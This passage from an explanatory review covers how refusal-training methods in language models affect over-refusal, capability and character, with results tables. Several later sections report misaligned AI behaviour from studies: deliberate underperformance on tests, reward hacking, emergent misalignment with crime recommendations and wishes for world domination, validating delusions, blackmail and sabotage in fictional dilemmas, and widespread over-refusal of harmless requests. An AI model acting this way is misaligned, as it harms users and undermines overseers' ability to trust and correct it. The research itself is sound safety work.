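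In Xue and colleagues' tests on this model, using reinforcement learning to teach refusals less rigidly mainly protected its behaviour on ordinary questions. Only closely matched harmless prompts reduced refusals of questions that sound dangerous. These results may not apply to distillation, and the study counted refusals by keyword, which can miss those with unusual wording.

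## Can the change be confined to chosen tokens or held within a set limit?

Harmless training prompts mainly protect a model's behaviour on similar prompts, and no dataset can cover every kind of prompt. Developers can also restrict the refusal training itself. A mask leaves some tokens out of the loss. A constraint sets a limit, such as a minimum probability of refusing, and training stops pushing the model further once it meets that limit.

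### A short phrase in place of a refusal

SafePath trains a reasoning model to begin its reasoning with a short, fixed safety phrase and applies no loss to anything after it. Even with this completely rigid target, SafePath has generally caused little over-refusal and left reasoning mostly intact, though it has also added little safety.

The KL calculation for refusal targets helps to explain this. Suppose the target is the phrase followed by whatever the reference model would have written next. The continuation adds nothing to the KL, so the total is minus the logarithm of the phrase's probability. For eight tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, that is 1.8 nats, compared with 6.7 for the thirty-token refusal considered earlier. A short phrase can still have a large KL, since eight tokens with a probability of 0.1 each would give 18.4 nats. But after the phrase the model can go back to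 its usual way of writing.

In Kim and Kim's experiment, even "Thank you for asking!" caused over-refusal, because a refusal rationale followed it in every training example. SafePath doesn't train any refusal to follow its phrase, so alarming words may trigger the phrase without triggering a refusal. This also explains the small gain in safety, since a model can write the phrase and then comply without increasing the loss. SafePath's harmless data may also partly explain its low over-refusal.

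### Fifty tokens from a teacher that refuses everything

*SafeSteer* uses a much harsher teacher, a copy of the model with a "refusal direction" added to its activations at every token. The researchers find this direction by comparing the model's internal activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions. The teacher refuses almost any request. It declined to say who Larry Page is and warned that cleaning a showerhead could be harmful.

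To build the mask, they have this teacher respond to harmless instructions and look for tokens that the steering makes more likely. At each of the first few positions, they record the 200 tokens whose log-probability increases most. The 50 tokens recorded most often become the safety tokens. The student then responds to 100 harmful prompts, and the loss compares the student's and teacher's probabilities on those 50 tokens only.

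The table shows average harmful responses on seven benchmarks and refusals of 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, all in percent.

| Model | Harmful responses: before | After | Harmless prompts refused: teacher | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87 | 0.91 | 96.3 | 2.24 | 3.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59 | 1.48 | 94.9 | 1.37 | 2.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26 | 4.06 | 100.0 | 2.11 | 2.24 |
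| Llama-3-8B | 3.75 | 3.54 | 99.9 | 1.61 | 1.24 |

The students picked up almost none of the teacher's over-refusal. As with PolicyAlign, the most obvious reason is that they trained only on harmful prompts, and only briefly (about 25 updates, assuming one per batch of four prompts).

The form of the loss may have helped as well. At each position it is

L = Σ p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)], summed over the 50 safety tokens,

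where p is the student's probability and q the teacher's. This is reverse KL with most of its terms missing, and the missing terms change where the minimum lies. Full reverse KL is lowest when the student matches the teacher. A single term p log(p/q) is lowest at p = q/e, which is about 37% of the teacher's probability. In the four-token example, with the three refusal openings as safety tokens, a student trained to the minimum would refuse about 35% of the time, compared with the teacher's 95%. The loss therefore raises refusals where they are rare and slightly lowers them where they are already common, which suits a teacher that refuses far too much.

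The researchers also tried rescaling the 50 probabilities to sum to one. On Qwen2.5-7B, harmful responses fell further, from 1.48% to 0.21%, but the average capability score fell from 69.2% to 66.1%. Llama-3.2-3B's score on school arithmetic dropped from 72.0% to 48.7%.

The researchers credit the mask with separating safety from everything else, but their evidence is limited. When they removed it, the average of one mathematics and one coding test fell by 0.4 to 3.9 points, or by up to 5.3 points when the models sampled their answers at random (temperature 1). This comparison covers neither safety nor over-refusal, so the unmasked loss may just have trained the models harder. AlpacaEval also contains ordinary requests, unlike the alarming ones in XSTest. The two Qwen models, which gained the most safety, refused more prompts, rising from 18 to 32 in one and from 11 to 22 in the other. The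 researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "unethical", so some of these may be proper answers.

The mask did not fully protect capability either. At temperature 1, Llama-3.2-3B's average score fell from 60.1% to 55.6%, mostly because of lower scores in mathematics and coding.

Choosing the wrong tokens can make a model much less safe. When the researchers picked safety tokens from the original model's responses instead of the teacher's, the list for Llama-3-8B was mostly line breaks. The trained model inserted empty paragraphs where it should have refused, and the attack success rate on one benchmark rose from 1% to 75%.

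### Keeping only the tokens that the teacher's instruction supports

A mask can also depend on the response instead of a fixed list. Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE-OPD*, query the teacher twice for each token in a response, once with its extra context and once without. The difference in log-probability is the "evidence" for that token:

e = log q(token, with context) − log q(token, without context).

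The loss includes only tokens with positive evidence. This is meant to transfer what the context adds without the side effects of matching the teacher on every token.

They did not test it on refusals. Their main experiment taught a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model to call itself "EdgeRunner AI", a name it would almost never produce unprompted. Plain self-distillation failed because the student never wrote the name, so there was nothing to reinforce. It worked once the student wrote half of its training responses with the context in its prompt. These "guided" runs reached a self-naming rate of 56% to 67% without the mask and 54% to 58% with it, and scores on a mathematics competition were about the same either way.

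The mask did not preserve anything that the unmasked runs had lost. Training only on tokens with negative or near-zero evidence never taught the model the name, which did show where the new behaviour came from. The protection came from a KL anchor to the original model. Without it, mathematics scores in the masked runs fell from 53.3% to 46.7% with one placement of the context in the prompt, and from 55.6% to 50.0% with the other. The mask also kept about two-thirds of the tokens, so the selection was not narrow.

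In a second experiment, where the context was a worked solution to a mathematics problem, the model trained with the mask scored at best 39.2% on new problems, well below its original 53.1%. Lazaridis and colleagues think the selected tokens revealed answers instead of teaching a method. Training on the near-zero tokens did not cause such a drop.

An instruction to refuse resembles the first experiment more than the second, but the mask would remove the correction at the token where a student starts to comply. In the four-token example, suppose the teacher without its instruction assigns the student's original probabilities. The evidence for "Sorry" is log(0.30/0.10), or 1.10, so the mask keeps it. The evidence for "Sure" is log(0.05/0.60), or −2.48, so the mask drops it. The student would therefore have to learn refusals from guided responses. The mask would also keep any change of style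 that the instruction encourages, and Liu and colleagues found that much of the divergence from a refusing teacher was unrelated to safety.

### Keeping refusals while teaching a task

Most work on constraints addresses the reverse problem, where refusals are the unrelated behaviour that needs protecting. A model already refuses harmful requests, and the developer wants it to keep refusing them after a customer fine-tunes it on a new task.

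An early method came from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argued that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, a pattern that OPSA's measurements also show, and so they restricted changes to those tokens most. Let r be a token's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the original. The loss for each token is

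−(2/β) log σ(β log r),

where σ is the logistic function. Its gradient equals that of ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by 2/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Once a token has become ten times as likely as before, the multiplier is 0.02 if β is 2, but still 0.89 if β is 0.1. A high β on the early tokens and a low one afterwards therefore limits how far the opening can change while the rest of the response adapts.

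Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, tested constrained fine-tuning of this kind on task data in which 10% of the examples were harmful. Under the constraint, Qwen2.5-7B did not improve at school arithmetic. Its accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 56.6% before training and 81.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 2 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. Neither model stayed safe, as both gave harmful responses to about 80% of HarmBench prompts.

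The paper's method, PACT, adds a KL term that covers 50 safety tokens at every position. It selects these tokens by comparing a chat model with its pretrained version on refusals of harmful prompts. The top ten include "I", "or", "can", "provide" and a comma, so the list is less specific to safety than its name suggests. Adding 5 to the logits of all 50 cut the attack success rate on the pretrained Qwen model from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting random tokens had no such effect. But this boost multiplies each token's odds relative to any token outside the list by almost 150, and the test doesn't show whether the model could still answer harmless questions.

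Wang and colleagues added PACT's components one at a time while Qwen2.5-7B learned to classify news articles:

| KL term | Task accuracy (%) | Harmful responses, StrongReject (%) | Harmful responses, HarmBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 89.3 | 36.7 | 73.0 |
| Safety tokens only | 88.5 | 25.9 | 69.0 |
| More weight on the strongest safety tokens | 89.2 | 18.9 | 51.5 |
| Reference partly without the prompt | 88.7 | 6.7 | 10.5 |
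| Less of that change after the early tokens | 89.1 | 5.8 | 13.5 |

The mask alone made only a small difference on HarmBench and didn't improve task accuracy. The largest gain came from changing the reference model's context. When a training example contains a harmful answer, the reference model predicts the next token after unsafe text and may stop favouring a refusal. PACT therefore mixes in the reference model's predictions made without the user's prompt. This suggests that, in distillation generally, the teacher's context can matter more than which tokens the student copies.

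SafeGrad, from Yi and colleagues, restricts the direction of each update. One gradient comes from the customer's data, and another from KL to the original model on 100 safety examples. If the two conflict, SafeGrad removes the part of the task gradient that opposes the safety gradient:

g′ = g_task − [(g_task · g_safety)/‖g_safety‖²] g_safety.

For example, if the safety gradient is (1, 0) and the task gradient is (−0.5, 1), the result is (0, 1). A small enough task update then leaves the safety loss on that batch unchanged.

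In the main test of SafeGrad, Gemma-3-4B learned to classify film reviews from data in which up to a quarter of the examples were harmful. At the highest proportion, 53.8% of its responses to harmful prompts were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 4.2% after SafeGrad. Task accuracy was almost the same (94.0% and 93.9%). SafeInstr, which mixes the safety examples into the task data as ordinary text, left 37.5% unsafe. SafeGrad also gives the safety gradient full weight at every step, whereas safety examples make up only about a tenth of SafeInstr's data, so the switch from text to probabilities doesn't account for the whole gap between the two methods.

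The two gradients conflicted only slightly. Their cosine was 0.02 with purely harmless task data and −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful. At −0.05, the projection removes a component only a twentieth as long as the task gradient. This suggests that much of the protection came from the KL loss and its weight.

To use the same idea in refusal training, a developer would reverse the roles and remove the part of the refusal gradient that conflicts with a benign anchor. One obstacle is that a KL anchor to the reference model has zero gradient at the start, when the two models are identical, so there is nothing to project against until the trained model has drifted.

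NSPO avoids this by restricting safety updates to directions that leave the model's representations of general tasks unchanged. *SafeSteer* reports that NSPO lowered harmful responses on Qwen3-4B from 2.9% to 1.2% with almost no loss of capability. On the other three models, it also preserved capability but did not reduce harmful responses. A strict enough limit on side effects can evidently also prevent the intended change.

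### A separate limit for every prompt

The methods so far limit an average over tokens or prompts. An average can look good even when the model fails badly on a few prompts, so Hounie and colleagues set a limit for each one. Their objective is to stay close to a helpful but unsafe model on harmless prompts, subject to two conditions:

- **Every unsafe prompt:** the probability of a stock refusal must be above a minimum.
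- **Every safe prompt:** the probability of that refusal must be below a maximum.

Each training prompt gets its own multiplier λ, which grows while the prompt breaks its limit and shrinks once it no longer does. Let v be the amount by which the prompt misses its limit, with negative values meaning that it is safely inside. The weight on that prompt's refusal loss is then

max(0, λ + 2αv),

where α is a fixed constant. Difficult prompts get more weight, and a prompt that is far enough inside its limit gets none. This removes one of the main problems with a rigid target. The refusal is still a fixed text, but training no longer keeps pushing it towards probability one after the model has learned to refuse.

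In practice, the limits apply to the average log-probability per token, so a model can meet the minimum even if it would seldom begin to refuse. One minimum tested was −0.24 nats per token. A ten-token refusal can meet it with a total of −2.4 nats, even if the first token has a probability of only 0.09 and the other nine are certain.

Their experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse. The table shows how often it refused new harmful prompts, how often a classifier judged its responses harmless on a second set of prompts, and how often a judge preferred its answers over the original model's on ordinary instructions, after correcting for length.

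| Method | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Responses judged harmless (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.0 | 29.9 | 50.0 |
| Limit on every prompt | 99.8 | 96.6 | 45.0 |
| Limit on the average, strict | 100.0 | 96.4 | 41.2 |
| Limit on the average, looser | 70.0 | 88.0 | 44.2 |
| Limit on every prompt, slightly relaxed | 73.0 | 76.6 | 46.8 |
| Limit on every prompt, very relaxed | 21.0 | 45.8 | 49.9 |
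| Safe-DPO (training on preferred and rejected responses) | 74.7 | 78.6 | 15.7 |

Setting a limit for each prompt kept the win rate about 4 points higher than limiting the average, at almost the same level of safety. The relaxed versions, which let training exceed a limit but penalise it for doing so, recovered most of the lost helpfulness, but only by letting many more harmful requests through.

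Hounie and colleagues attribute the advantage to staying closer to the original model, but their figures for this conflict. Under the strict average limit, the KL on ordinary instructions is 5 in one table and 0.17 in another, and the lower figure is about the same as for the method with a limit on every prompt. The win rates are better evidence. Hounie and colleagues didn't use an over-refusal benchmark, and the safe prompts in the second condition are ordinary instructions. Like ordinary chat anchors, these prompts may do little to prevent refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

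They also describe a setting in which the method failed, which shows that a guarantee for every training prompt does not necessarily extend to every user's prompts. With a different safety data set, the limits changed the model's probabilities on training prompts but had almost no effect on new ones. They got their main results after switching to a filtered data set covering violence, financial crime and privacy, and they measured refusals on new prompts from the same three categories.

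### When a limit must cost something

In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) analyse a model that learns a task while a penalty with weight w keeps it close to some safety data. For a prompt x, let s be the distribution of responses in the safety data and t the distribution in the task data. Let S(x) be the prompt's share of the safety data. They prove that

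extra task loss ≤ w Σ S(x) KL(s‖t),

where the sum covers only prompts that appear in both data sets. If no prompt appears in both, the extra loss is zero, however strict the penalty.

The proof assumes that one model can give the ideal responses to both sets of prompts, and that training finds that model. Under those assumptions, a model can refuse to help kill a person and still help kill a Python process, because the prompts are different. Real models over-refuse the second prompt because they use the same weights for both prompts and generalise from limited data. Better targets, masks and anchors can in principle remove this over-refusal.

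The theorem gives only an upper limit on the extra task loss, so it does not show that overlap must cause any, but in a simple case some is unavoidable. Suppose both data sets consist of one identical prompt, answered in 90% of the task examples and refused in 90% of the safety examples. With w = 1, the best compromise is to answer half the time. The extra task loss is then 0.37 nats, well below the theorem's limit of 1.76. No mask or change of loss function can make the model match both data sets. Dual-use requests can create the same conflict, since a curious student and a criminal may type the same words. OpenAI's safe completions ease the conflict by allowing partial answers.

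A limit on the distance from the reference model has a similar minimum cost if it applies to the harmful prompts themselves. Treating all refusals as one outcome can't increase the KL, so a model that refuses with probability b, where the reference model refuses with probability a, has a KL of at least

b log(b/a) + (1 − b) log[(1 − b)/(1 − a)].

Raising the refusal rate on a prompt from 5% to 95% requires a KL divergence of at least 2.65 nats from the original model on that prompt, whichever training target is used. If a developer caps the divergence below that, the refusal rate will stay below 95%. This minimum does not apply to a cap that covers only harmless prompts.

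Chen and colleagues' experiments fit the theorem but provide little evidence about refusals, because their "safety" data was Orca, a collection of general instructions. A Llama-2-7B model trained to keep its performance on Orca had the smallest extra loss when the new task was editing code, whose prompts overlap little with Orca's. Chen and colleagues also tried limiting how far the weights could move. This preserved the old behaviour well but hindered learning of the new task more than the penalty on safety data did. A limit on the weights applies to every prompt, including those where the developer wants the model's behaviour to change.

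## Does training on refusals shift a model's character or values?

A model can keep its benchmark scores and still change in how honest it is, how it describes itself or what it recommends. These changes are different from refusals spreading to new topics, as happened when Qwen3-8B learned to refuse political propaganda and then refused many harmless questions. The best-known change of this kind is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly in general. For example, *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) describes a model that had learned to write code with hidden security flaws and then suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question.

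No known study compares the honesty, persona or values of models trained on rigid refusals with those of models trained on distillation-style refusals. The nearest evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from experiments that remove refusals instead of adding them.

### Declining questions of fact

A model is being honest when it declines a question because it lacks the answer, so refusal training could make a model more honest about gaps in its knowledge, or just make it decline more often.

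In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models to refuse unsafe requests, to decline questions beyond their knowledge, or to do both. The table shows TriviaQA results, in percent, for models trained on only one kind of refusal. The last column gives the share of attempted answers that were correct.

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct when answering |
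|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 63.1 | 19.8 | 17.2 | 76 |
| | Safety refusals | 48.5 | 19.2 | 32.3 | 72 |
| | Knowledge refusals | 51.6 | 8.7 | 39.7 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 45.3 | 30.3 | 24.5 | 60 |
| | Safety refusals | 39.5 | 20.6 | 40.0 | 66 |
| | Knowledge refusals | 43.8 | 11.0 | 45.2 | 80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 68.2 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 78 |
| | Safety refusals | 45.5 | 12.6 | 41.9 | 78 |
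| | Knowledge refusals | 53.3 | 9.2 | 37.5 | 85 |

After safety training, the share of trivia questions the models declined to answer rose by 15 to 30 percentage points. If the models had become better at declining questions they would get wrong, the answers they still gave should have been more accurate. Accuracy on those answers rose for all three models after knowledge training, but only for Qwen after safety training. For Llama and Gemma, the extra refusals seem to reflect refusal spreading to harmless questions, with no gain in honesty.

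Safety refusals and knowledge refusals overlap in the models' activations, which may explain the spread. Son and colleagues compared activations on refused prompts with those on closely matched prompts that the models answered. The average difference pointed in a similar direction for both kinds of refusal, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they agreed most. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also identified knowledge refusals with 81% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above chance.

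The order of training had a large effect too. These are the results, in percent, for models that learned both kinds of refusal:

| Model | MMLU: before | Knowledge first | Safety first | XSTest refused: before | Knowledge first | Safety first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62.9 | 61.8 | 46.6 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0 | 70.5 | 61.5 | 35.3 | 18.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.2 | 69.6 | 60.3 | 82.8 | 32.4 | 84.2 |

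The models that started with safety also refused more harmful requests on AdvBench (92% to 95%, compared with 64% to 73%). Son and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses answers broadly, before knowledge training can make the model selective. A simpler explanation for the over-refusal is that the last stage has the most influence. Knowledge training alone raised Llama's refusals on XSTest to 59.6%, while safety training alone lowered them to 12.4%, because the safety data also trains models to answer harmless prompts. But this doesn't explain the drop in MMLU, since Llama scored 46.6% after safety and then knowledge training, well below its scores after knowledge training alone (65.5%) and safety training alone (57.4%).

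Both orders use the same refusals, so a model's earlier refusal training can matter as much as the target. Comparisons that start from chat models may partly reflect the developer's earlier refusal training.

### How refusals differ inside the model

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) avoided that problem by starting from base models. It compared plain fine-tuning on refusals, fine-tuning on refusals preceded by reasoning, and ORPO, which trains a model to prefer a good response over a bad one for the same prompt. The first two methods used the same 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used a different set of 11,179. Results are given as percentages.

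| Model | XSTest refused: plain | With reasoning | ORPO | Harmful responses (StrongReject): plain | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 | 34.3 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 | 31.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

Adding reasoning to the refusals reduced both harmful responses and over-refusal on all three models, in line with Kim and Kim's results for rationales. It also changed how the models computed a refusal. On each model, plain fine-tuning and ORPO produced refusal directions in the activations that were more similar to each other than to the one produced by training with reasoning. On Llama and Qwen, the signal along this direction peaked in the middle layers after plain fine-tuning but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

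So the form of the target can change the mechanism behind a refusal as well as its wording. Nguyen and colleagues tested only safety, over-refusal and general knowledge, so it is unknown whether this affects character. Reasoning did not improve general knowledge. On 200 MMLU questions, Llama scored 35.5% after plain fine-tuning, 31.5% with reasoning and 28.5% after ORPO. Pushing Llama's activations strongly towards refusal reduced these scores to between 0% and 4%, whereas Gemma's scores stayed fairly stable under similar steering. Refusal therefore seems more closely tied to general ability in some models than in others.

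### Removing refusals on one topic

If refusals on different topics share a mechanism, removing them on one topic should weaken them on others. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, tested this on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected each model's own refusals on a single topic and trained the model to make them less likely. Let r be a refusal's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the original. The loss is

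(2/β) log(1 + r^β).

Its gradient makes the refusal less likely, acting at full strength when r is 1 and weakening as r approaches zero. The training requires no harmful answers, so any side effects come from unlearning the refusals.

The topic in the main experiment was "safety", which covered 637 harmful prompts from public benchmarks. Mushtaq and colleagues then tried to restore refusals on the other topics by adding examples of such refusals, along with ordinary Alpaca examples. The table gives refusal rates for most topics, and MMLU accuracy, in percent.

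| Topic | Mistral: before | Removed | Restored | Qwen: before | Removed | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
| Religious bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 100.0 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
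| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| MMLU accuracy | 59.1 | 58.0 | 58.2 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 70.2 |

Cybersecurity refusals fell almost as far as the refusals that Mushtaq and colleagues meant to remove, while MMLU scores barely changed. Removing only cybersecurity refusals had a narrower effect. It lowered safety refusals from 94% to 64% on Mistral and from 98% to 91% on Qwen, but changed refusal rates on most other topics by only a few points. Before training, Mistral's internal representation of safety overlapped broadly with those of the other topics, while its representation of cybersecurity overlapped mainly with that of safety. This fits the idea that coupling between prompts determines how far a change spreads.

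The added examples fully restored cybersecurity refusals on Mistral but only partly on Qwen. They only partly restored bias refusals on both models. The examples came from the affected topics, so the models were relearning those refusals directly, and the test doesn't show that a general repair would work.

Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread emergent misalignment, but they measured only refusal rates. A model that stops refusing questions about religion has not necessarily become prejudiced or dishonest.

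### Models trained never to refuse

Researchers looked at character more directly in a 2026 study of helpful-only models. Developers train these models to comply with every request so they can use them for work such as testing for dangerous capabilities. The study covered five existing models, including helpful-only versions of Claude and a version of Qwen3-32B called Jinx.

Jinx often showed severe emergent misalignment. It recommended crimes to users and expressed a wish for world domination. The helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 showed a milder form, mostly expressing a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Most of the models also validated users' delusions and kept helping with harmful requests when a system prompt told them to refuse.

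Their new behaviour often seemed shallow. Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests, and both it and Jinx often expressed regret when asked about harmful answers they had just given. It may therefore be easier to change whether a model refuses than to change the ethical views it expresses.

The developers had not published how they trained these models, so the researchers trained three of their own, starting from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train the models to comply with harmful requests, and included mathematics problems to preserve general ability. The new models had many of the same faults as the developers' models, and misalignment generally increased as training went on. Severe misalignment did not appear when the researchers replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data, so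 fine-tuning alone was not the cause.

Researchers trained one Qwen model on harmful answers from three sources, with identical prompts, and the amount of misalignment varied with the source. In a smaller, informal experiment, another researcher found that answers with an obedient or enthusiastic tone caused much more misalignment than neutral instructions. These results suggest that the style of a refusal might also shape a model's character, although neither experiment trained models to refuse.

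Refusals can also conceal a model's existing leanings. Qwen3.5-35B gave answers favouring the Chinese Communist Party on 72.5% of politically sensitive questions, and these answers and refusals together made up 93.5% of its responses. After its refusal direction was removed from the weights, the model no longer refused, but it favoured the party on 96.5% of the questions. Refusal training could likewise appear to change a model's values when it has only changed whether existing leanings show in its answers.

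There is some evidence that earlier safety training protects a model's character. Base models trained to comply often showed more emergent misalignment than models that started with safety training. OpenAI found a similar pattern when it rewarded versions of its reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect information or insecure code, and misalignment was strongest in a helpful-only version. However, safety training covers more than refusals, so the protection may come from something else.

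Full compliance does not have to produce these faults. The researchers wrote a constitution describing a well-behaved helpful-only character and trained models on conversations about it, adding synthetic documents based on it in some runs. This reduced misalignment and expressions of regret, and made the models more responsive to instructions to refuse. However, the models still validated delusions, and those trained on the documents more often underperformed deliberately on arithmetic tests when a high score would have threatened their goals. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that synthetic documents also failed to protect models from emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a task.

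### A KL penalty against emergent misalignment

Another way to protect a model's character is to keep it close to the original model while training it on harmful data. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly bad answers in four fields, penalising KL divergence from the original model on the same examples. They compared this with mixing in 5% ordinary instruction data, selected because misaligned models assigned the answers much lower probability than an aligned model did.

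The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, which should be low, and to questions in the field the model was trained on, which should stay high if the model has learned the task.

| Training data | General: no defence | KL penalty | Selected data | Same field: no defence | KL penalty | Selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
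| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The KL penalty removed at least 90% of the general misalignment in every field, but it also reduced what the model learned in that field by between a third and three-fifths. The selected data prevented at least as much misalignment and barely reduced learning. Each result comes from one run.

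On harmless tasks, how much the penalty reduced accuracy depended on how unfamiliar the task was. When Kaczér and colleagues changed the meanings of the arithmetic operators, accuracy reached 30% to 38% with ordinary fine-tuning but stayed at or below 1% with the penalty. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, where accuracy rose from zero to 44.6% with it and 41.6% without it. They also cite evidence that emergent misalignment can return after a little further training without the penalty.

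Much of the penalty's downside probably comes from applying it to the same examples that teach the task. In refusal training, the penalty would hold the model close to its old answers on harmful prompts, which conflicts with teaching it to refuse. A benign anchor avoids this conflict by applying the penalty to other prompts.

Another group took that approach when they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. They applied the KL penalty to about 300 separate examples of good behaviour. With emergent misalignment as the measure, this balanced learning and alignment better than cross-entropy on the text of the same examples, so matching a distribution did better than imitating fixed text. But the two methods differed in the source of the target as well as the loss, because the probabilities came from the original model and the text came from an outside data set, some of which the researchers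 thought was poor.

Kaczér and colleagues separately tested the effect of the answers' source by mixing in either external answers to harmless prompts or the original model's own answers to prompts from the same data set. Each led to less misalignment than the other in two of the four fields. The model's own answers led to fewer incoherent responses in all four, with the largest difference after security training (17.0% compared with 26.1%).

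They also found that refusals were not the best examples for preventing misalignment. Their selection method tended to pick refusals because misaligned models rarely refuse. When they removed the refusals from the selected data, general misalignment fell further in all four fields, for example from 3.4% to 1.5% after medical training, and incoherent answers became less common. The version with refusals still worked much better than no defence, so the refusals seemed to take the place of more useful examples rather than corrupt the model's character.

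### Examples of good behaviour and the reasons for it

The content of the examples mattered even more in experiments at Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model did not take the harmful option. This only reduced misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15%.

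They then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt, which they removed before training, much as ThinkSafe does with refusals. The best instruction produced responses that discussed the model's ethics and values, and training on them cut misaligned behaviour to about 3%. Limiting every data set to 8,000 examples gave similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. Both versions fine-tuned the model on fixed text, which suggests a fixed target can change behaviour broadly if it includes good reasons.

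Training on conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice worked better still, although the model never practises resisting temptation itself. Three million tokens of this advice matched the improvement from about 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its responses to fit its constitution, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%.

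Training directly on cases like those in a test can hide a wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in a blackmail test and almost never resorted to blackmail there. In very different situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. OpenAI, however, reports that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits made a model more truthful and more open to correction, even on tests unrelated to the training.

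These experiments did not compare chat refusals, but they suggest that a stock refusal would do little to improve a model's values, because it contains no reasons. The same may be true of a distillation-style target if the teacher is instructed only to refuse briefly, as in OPSA. The effect of distillation also depends on the teacher's character. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) that students picked up more of a teacher's misalignment through distillation than through fine-tuning on its text.

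## When does distillation itself disturb behaviour?

Besides misalignment, student models can pick up subtler habits from a teacher's answers, even when those answers look ordinary. A developer who trains a model on another model's refusals may therefore also pass on some of that model's other habits.

### Habits in ordinary answers

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios. In one scenario, a planned change carries a two percent chance of injury. One version learned to delay the change until the risk was gone, and the other learned to go ahead. They then tested both versions on ManagerBench, which makes an AI agent choose between its operational goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The harm-avoiding version chose the safe option 56.3% of the time and the harm-accepting version 24.9%, although their general ability and their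 refusals of harmful requests were nearly the same.

Both versions and the original model then answered science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all of them could answer correctly. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. Tang and Yen fine-tuned three smaller student models on each teacher's answers and measured what percentage of the time the students chose the safe option.

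| Student | Before | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

The choice of teacher made a difference of 15 to 28 points. Even training on science answers from the original teacher, which had no special training, raised students' harm avoidance by 10 to 21 points. The more cautious students also became less willing to act when only property was at risk, which resembles over-refusal. After training on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers, Granite acted in 81.7% of those cases, down from 94.7%.

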